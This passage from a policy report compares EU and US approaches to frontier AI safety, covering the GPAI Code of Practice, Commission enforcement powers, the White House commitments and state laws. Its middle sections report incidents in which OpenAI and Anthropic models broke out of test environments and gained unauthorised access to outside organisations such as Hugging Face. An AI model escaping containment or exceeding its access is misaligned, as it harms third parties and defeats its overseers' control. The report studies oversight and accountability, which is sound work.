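Summaries of Model Reports are harder to count because the Code does not provide for a public register of them. Several developers publish system cards or model cards with each major release, describing test results and safeguards much as a summary would. But companies were publishing these cards long before the Code existed, and readers usually cannot tell whether a company regards its card as the summary it promised.

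In the Model Report, signatories must give the AI Office each model's system prompt and the principles it should follow, but they rarely publish either. Of the signatories that the Future of Life Institute examined, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed specification of how their models should behave, and only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts. Google and Mistral had published neither, though they may have given both to the AI Office.

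### How frameworks changed after signing

The Code came out in July 2025, and two signatories had revised their frameworks by late September. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new versions line by line.

xAI replaced its February 2025 draft on 20 August, less than three weeks after the Commission listed it as a signatory. The draft had committed the company to having outside teams attack its safeguards, but in the new version it only "may" give such teams access to unredacted documents. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI "may" do so. The company also removed specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

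Google published its new version on 22 September. It dropped details of how Google would monitor models after release, and removed a reference to doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for automated AI research. It also replaced references to three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". When deciding on a release, Google may now consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. The AI Office later said companies should use this kind of clause only in exceptional circumstances.

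The same revision brought Google closer to the Code in other ways. It added harmful manipulation to the risks Google tracks, a change that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) links directly to the Code's list of systemic risks. It also extended the framework to misaligned models and to models Google uses internally. Google's framework therefore covers more risks, but its commitments on each are less precise.

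Anthropic made the most prominent change. In February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. SaferAI had already finished scoring, so Anthropic's 34% applies to the older version. Unlike xAI and Google, Anthropic published a long explanation, which at least lets outsiders judge its reasons. A Future of Life Institute reviewer was unpersuaded and argued that dropping the commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

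The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Signing the Code does not explain the trend, because Meta never signed it and OpenAI's latest framework in the SaferAI study predates it. Competition is a more likely cause, since several of the new clauses refer to what rivals do.

A signatory that loosens its public policy is still bound by its promise to the AI Office not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. But each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so it could raise that limit and still technically keep the promise.

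### Are signatories more open than other companies?

Two studies compare signatories with other developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models, puts signatories 11.2 points ahead on average. Most of the difference comes from information about what happens after release, such as how people use a model. Scores vary widely within both groups. The signatories include one of the highest scorers, IBM, and one of the lowest, xAI, while AI21 Labs scores well without having signed.

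In June 2026, *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, found almost no overall difference between signatories' models (27.6) and the rest (26.3). Signatories' models did clearly better on use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%), but this barely outweighed their lower scores elsewhere.

The studies agree that signatories do better at telling customers how to use a model. Companies have a commercial reason to share this information, since businesses want instructions and known limitations before they buy. Companies gain much less by disclosing their training data, and signing seems to have made no difference there.

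The training summary is a stricter test because the law requires every provider to publish one. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had published none by January 2026. By August, the four companies had published only incomplete ones. Mistral's summary did not name the company's crawlers, although the copyright chapter commits Mistral to publishing information about them. Mistral may have kept that promise on another page, but website owners would reasonably expect to find the names in the summary.

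Companies also report on themselves. At the end of July 2026, two days before fines became possible, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such accounts help readers find the relevant policies, but the company chooses what to include.

### What outsiders cannot check

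Outsiders can check some promises. A photographer can see whether a signatory names a contact for copyright complaints, and a website owner can use server logs to see whether a crawler obeys robots.txt. A downstream provider can ask for documentation and record how long it takes to arrive.

Outsiders cannot check whether companies comply with most of the safety chapter, because the full Frameworks and Model Reports are confidential, as are incident reports and the measures that protect a model from theft. Someone who reads that a model passed a test for biological risk does not know how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, or whether the company ran other tests with worse results.

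Brundage and colleagues argue that greater transparency would not solve this by itself, because some details must stay secret and most need expert interpretation. Companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside testers' work, even when they give the testers special access. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation.

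The Future of Life Institute found few signs of independent checks of this kind. Its reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". OpenAI disclosed that external testing of one model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Code does not require a general audit, but signatories must normally have independent evaluators test each model for each systemic risk. The reviewers' comments raise doubts about how well companies do this, but they are not conclusive, because a company may have used one of the chapter's exceptions or sent unpublished evaluators' reports to the AI Office.

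### Did signing change what companies do?

There is good evidence that the Code mainly wrote down existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with companies' own policies and reports, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. A statement in one report does not prove that a company follows the practice for every model, so the Code may still have made occasional practices regular. But a leading developer that signed in August 2025 was agreeing to much that it had already described as its policy.

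This also makes it harder to compare signatories with other companies. Companies that already had safety teams and written procedures could sign with little extra work, so they would probably score better than the rest even if signing had no effect.

Improvement is also hard to credit to the Code because other pressures arrived at the same time. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). They had the Seoul pledge to honour, and California passed a law that year requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. Meta, which faced these pressures but did not sign the Code, rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index between winter 2025 and summer 2026. It also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave.

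Google's decision to track harmful manipulation is the change that the Code most plausibly caused. Few companies covered this risk in their public frameworks, the Code requires signatories to cover it, and Google added it within weeks of signing. The Taskforce may also have changed how companies monitor their models or inform rightsholders, but no one has yet measured this.

There is stronger evidence that the law has changed companies' behaviour than that signing the code has. The big developers published their training summaries, which the law requires from signatories and non-signatories alike, in the months before the Commission could impose fines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, written before fines were possible, judged that EU policy had so far had minimal impact on companies' openness, partly because there were no penalties yet.

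## What changed when the Commission could enforce the rules?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to make AI companies answer questions, open their models to inspection, correct their practices and pay fines. By early December it had publicly used only the first of these powers, sending information requests to more than 30 companies. It was also preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories of the Code whose models had broken out of test environments. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing, and both cases may depend on the answer.

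### What the Commission can do, and in what order

The Act arranges the Commission's powers from mild to severe.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Require documents and written answers | To check whether a provider meets its duties |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | If the answers are insufficient, or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel |
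| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market | In the most serious cases |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a fine of up to 3% of global turnover | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to respond |

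The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding access to its model or corrective measures. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. For example, a company might promise to have outsiders check its test environments every three months. Unlike a commitment in the Code, that promise would be enforceable once the Commission made it binding.

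Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement.

The same regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how the Commission evaluates a model. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the source code, the parameters and the servers that run the model. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to answer them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must look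 at their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can fine a provider. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the breach ended, but each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission sent its only request in March 2027, it could impose a fine until March 2032.

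A model provider that ignores a request from the Commission can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the maximum that Article 101 sets for all breaches by these providers. Mondaq reports this correctly, but Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, which is the maximum under a different rule, on misleading national authorities about AI systems.

The European Commission announced that the AI Office also opened complaint channels when enforcement began. Downstream providers can report a model provider they believe has broken the Act, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an information request, according to Mondaq. The public complaint tool covers AI systems but not models, so an author who thinks a provider's training summary is inadequate has no equivalent channel.

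The office has few people to use these powers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official says the office has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would "set the tone for years".

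### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions the post.

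One set of requests went to makers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give external evaluators, and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Some developers received no security request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

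The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not joined the office's informal dialogues. The office asked them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. The number is uncertain because Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave the figure of 30 for both sets combined, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Some of the recipients were Chinese.

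The Commission would not name the companies, saying that these were "simple requests for information". The phrase could suggest that answering was optional, because EU law lets a company decline a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a request by formal decision. But the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) therefore advises providers to set up internal procedures for answering, with legal review and accuracy checks.

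Christoph had suggested in May that the office could either ask every signatory how it was meeting its commitments, which would give it a baseline, or wait for a particular failure. Instead, the office questioned companies it knew too little about and companies that had not published their summaries, which anyone could check. This partly fits the promise of lighter supervision for signatories, but the companies that avoided questions seem to have done so by talking to the office, not just by signing.

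The content of the security requests bears on whether the Code is truly voluntary. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that using external experts to test a very capable model is "an obligation of the AI Act". Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outsiders, and a recital accepts either internal or independent external testing. The Code, by contrast, normally requires external evaluators. If the AI Office enforces the Act as Virkkunen described it, companies that refused the Code will still have to meet one of the Code's most demanding commitments or explain why their own testing is just as good.

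### Two signatories whose models broke out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Both companies had signed the whole Code, including its commitments on loss of control and cyber offence.

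The Commission first handled the matter informally. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, officials said they were in talks with both companies (The Financial Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official said the providers had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", and did not rule out a more formal response (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). When the Commission confirmed the first information requests a month later, Regnier mentioned very recent exchanges with both companies about cybersecurity but would not say whether either had received a request.

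The Commission became more open in October. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen told the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. The experts warned her that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

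Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the office sent the two companies more specific questions. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents had been doing.

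Press reports differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents. Bloomberg says October, but according to Virkkunen the earlier requests covered general subjects and the questions about incidents followed on 6 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company. Most likely, the October reports concerned the general requests, whose recipients the Commission had until then refused to name.

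KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was still the position on 6 December. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

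Even if proceedings open soon, a fine is probably a long way off. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The politics are also difficult. Donald Trump had already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies over an €890 million fine against Google under another law, and Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the US.

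### Does the Act apply to a model still under test?

The Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes, but this exception is of little help to the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

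A Commission official made a narrower argument to Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

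Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A company whose model escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone, however much damage follows. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion, which the Commission would also have to overcome. The comparison with a virus is a better argument for changing the law than for reading the current exemption as ending when a model escapes.

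Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Act, providers are also expected to notify the Commission of some models before training has finished. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests it may rely on this argument instead of the one about market impact.

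The exemption for models before release may not cover all the models involved. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies OpenAI's models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable unreleased model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If it was on the EU market at the time of the test, the exemption would not cover it. Euronews, however, reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market.

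Timing is a separate problem for any fine. The duties applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. A fine would be easier to defend if it covered failures that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that a company had not corrected. According to KultureGeek, the Commission has asked both companies how they have changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

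The Code goes further than the exemption seems to allow. Signatories of the safety chapter recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. They also promise to isolate models and to check the risks before continuing development. Both companies therefore accepted responsibility for safety during testing, whatever the Act requires.

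That acceptance does not extend the Act, because a voluntary text cannot give the Commission powers that the legislature withheld. But the Commission can argue that the Code interprets Article 55 correctly, since the Commission assessed the Code as adequate a year before the incidents and the companies signed it. Virkkunen also says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A court would probably treat the Code as useful background and decide the case on the wording of the Act.

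If the Commission loses the argument, it could still act once the tested models are released. Their providers must then show that they have assessed the risks, and a company whose model had escaped during testing would have to explain what it had changed. The exemption might therefore delay enforcement more than prevent it, except for models that are never released.

### Did the Code produce the early notice?

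The Commission knew about both incidents before the public did, as a reporting system should ensure, but it is less clear that the Code was responsible. The Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents, and the Code adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both companies had also been open to informal contact with the AI Office. Neither the official who described the early notice nor Virkkunen attributed it to the Code.

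Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. Its test began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx, but neither the company nor the Commission has said publicly when OpenAI realised what had happened and when it told the office. OpenAI had another reason to speak early, since Hugging Face was a victim and could have gone public itself.

The Code may have mattered most because the law was uncertain. If Scannell is right that the Act does not reach testing, the companies may have had no legal duty to report, and their promise under the Code would have been the clearest formal reason to do so. A comparison with Meta would help to test this, because Meta did not sign the Code and Borak lists it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If the Commission learned of Meta's case from the press but heard about the others from OpenAI and Anthropic,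 that would suggest that signing made a difference. Virkkunen did not say which cases she had read about.

The notice was also incomplete. The AI Office judged the first documents insufficient, and three months after the incidents became public it was still asking how many there had been. The companies themselves may not have known about some of them. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 past test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The Code's reporting deadlines don't help with an incident that nobody has noticed, and the outside sources that signatories promise to monitor are unlikely to reveal a test that went wrong without the company noticing.

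OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to face formal proceedings, even though both had signed the code and disclosed their incidents themselves. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say little. The Commission can counter this by treating companies that conceal incidents more harshly than those that disclose them. Article 101 allows this because fines depend on the nature and gravity of the breach, and a company can be fined just for giving the AI Office misleading answers.

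## How do voluntary commitments work in the United States?

American AI companies have twice made joint safety promises to the White House, under Joe Biden in 2023 and under Donald Trump in 2026. Neither set of promises carries a penalty, and neither administration named a body to check whether companies kept them. A promise can still have legal force indirectly, through consumer-protection law or a contract. California law requires large developers to publish and follow their safety policies, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

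### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight commitments:

- test major new models, with outside experts as well as staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
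- share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, including by insiders;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to detect them;
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
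- carry out research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- support AI projects on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover weaker models a company might release. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

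The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest.

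The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed testing agreements with it.

Watermarking was the highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

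Protection of model weights scored lowest. The paper gives its average as both 17% and 23%, and it ranks last with either figure. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies with no points but which receives all three points in the score tables.

That result is weak evidence of poor security, because a company that guards its weights well has good reason to keep its methods private. The low score for rewarding outside reports (34%) is more informative, since a reward scheme cannot work if nobody knows about it.

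The study has other limits. A yes-or-no score cannot distinguish a token effort from a thorough one. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company that would have tested its models anyway still earned the points. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, co-led the drafting of the EU Code's transparency chapter, though the paper describes the two projects as unrelated.

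Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, fit each company's role, and require companies to publish what they have done. A 2024 White House agreement on sexual images made without consent already set different obligations for different companies.

### NIST's framework and the government's testing centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: assigning responsibility for risk, identifying the risks in a given use, measuring them, and acting on them. Organisations can follow as much of it as they like, and no authority certifies the result. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*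 (2024) described the framework as widely adopted in the US and abroad. That is hard to verify, because organisations need not tell anyone they use it.

NIST's voluntary framework can still have legal effect. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's companion guide on generative AI, which gives the guide an effect somewhat like that of the EU Code. But the government can also easily rewrite the framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

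NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The centre announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

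NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with those three companies in May 2026. Under the agreements, government staff can test models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand such access but had not publicly used that power by December 2026.

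The centre is nonetheless weak. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others expect the closer relationship to bring the centre more influence and money.

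By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

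### Federal policy under Trump

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place. He then told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*.

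Policy began to change in spring 2026, as models became better at hacking. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware, an early draft order would have required government review before release, and a later one asked for 90 days of voluntary access.

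Trump cancelled the signing of the later draft in May, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The president signed a shorter version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before other partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

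The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final, but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a company that joins has agreed to do.

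### The 2026 White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 voluntary commitments but did not sign the accord. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign the EU Code.

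According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check those controls. An independent outsider should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee this work.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

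| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping the accord (an aim only) | January 2027 |

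These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because each company committed to hiring an auditor by December 31. But Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor's work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it lists no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

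An audit of a company's controls goes further than the EU Code in one respect, because the Code normally requires outside testing of each model but no general audit. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the government has no right to see their findings. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to answer to someone independent.

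### How a voluntary promise can become binding

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company does not have to make safety promises to its customers, but it may not mislead them about any promises it does make.

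Privacy policies show how US regulators can enforce voluntary commitments. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' data, and Facebook settled under an order that prohibited further misrepresentations. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek large penalties once the company is under an order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, many of which allow penalties for a first offence.

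The 2023 AI commitments are harder to enforce because they are vague, which also made them difficult to score. The companies promised, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is harder to say what would break that promise than to show that a company falsely told customers it had hired an external auditor. A regulator would also have to show that a promise made to a president was likely to influence customers.

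A contract can be more precise. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to follow its own published safety policy, and sue if it does not. The federal government also sets conditions as a buyer. Under a July 2025 order on "woke AI", agencies may buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and must write those principles into their contracts. Agencies could add the accord's safety controls in the same way. However, normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and they can agree to waive its terms.

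### Promises that became law in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's law closely.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
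| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
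| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the laws cover fewer models. Smaller companies that have trained a model above the threshold also have some duties in California, such as reporting incidents.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk and protects the model's weights. The state does not decide how much risk is too much, but it can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about its compliance. Many of these companies had already pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish such frameworks, and SB 53 made this a legal duty.

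This design gives companies a reason to word their frameworks loosely. A company that writes that it "will" delay a dangerous release can break its policy, but it probably cannot if it writes only that it "may" do so. Companies must publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, which makes it harder to loosen the framework quietly.

The public learns more under SB 53 than under the EU Code, whose signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Californian authorities receive less information than the EU's AI Office, which gets each signatory's full Framework and Model Reports. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion risks penalties of $1 million per violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU.

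The definition of a serious incident in California's SB 53 is narrow too. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. No one was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, so SB 53 probably did not require a report.

The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the prohibition was dropped during negotiations with the governor. In September 2026 California passed another law, the first in any state to set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Standard.

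The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some federal funding from states with burdensome AI laws. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* describes his earlier orders as asserting federal pre-emption, meaning that federal policy overrides state law. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The June 2026 order does not mention state AI laws.

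### The American case for voluntary commitments

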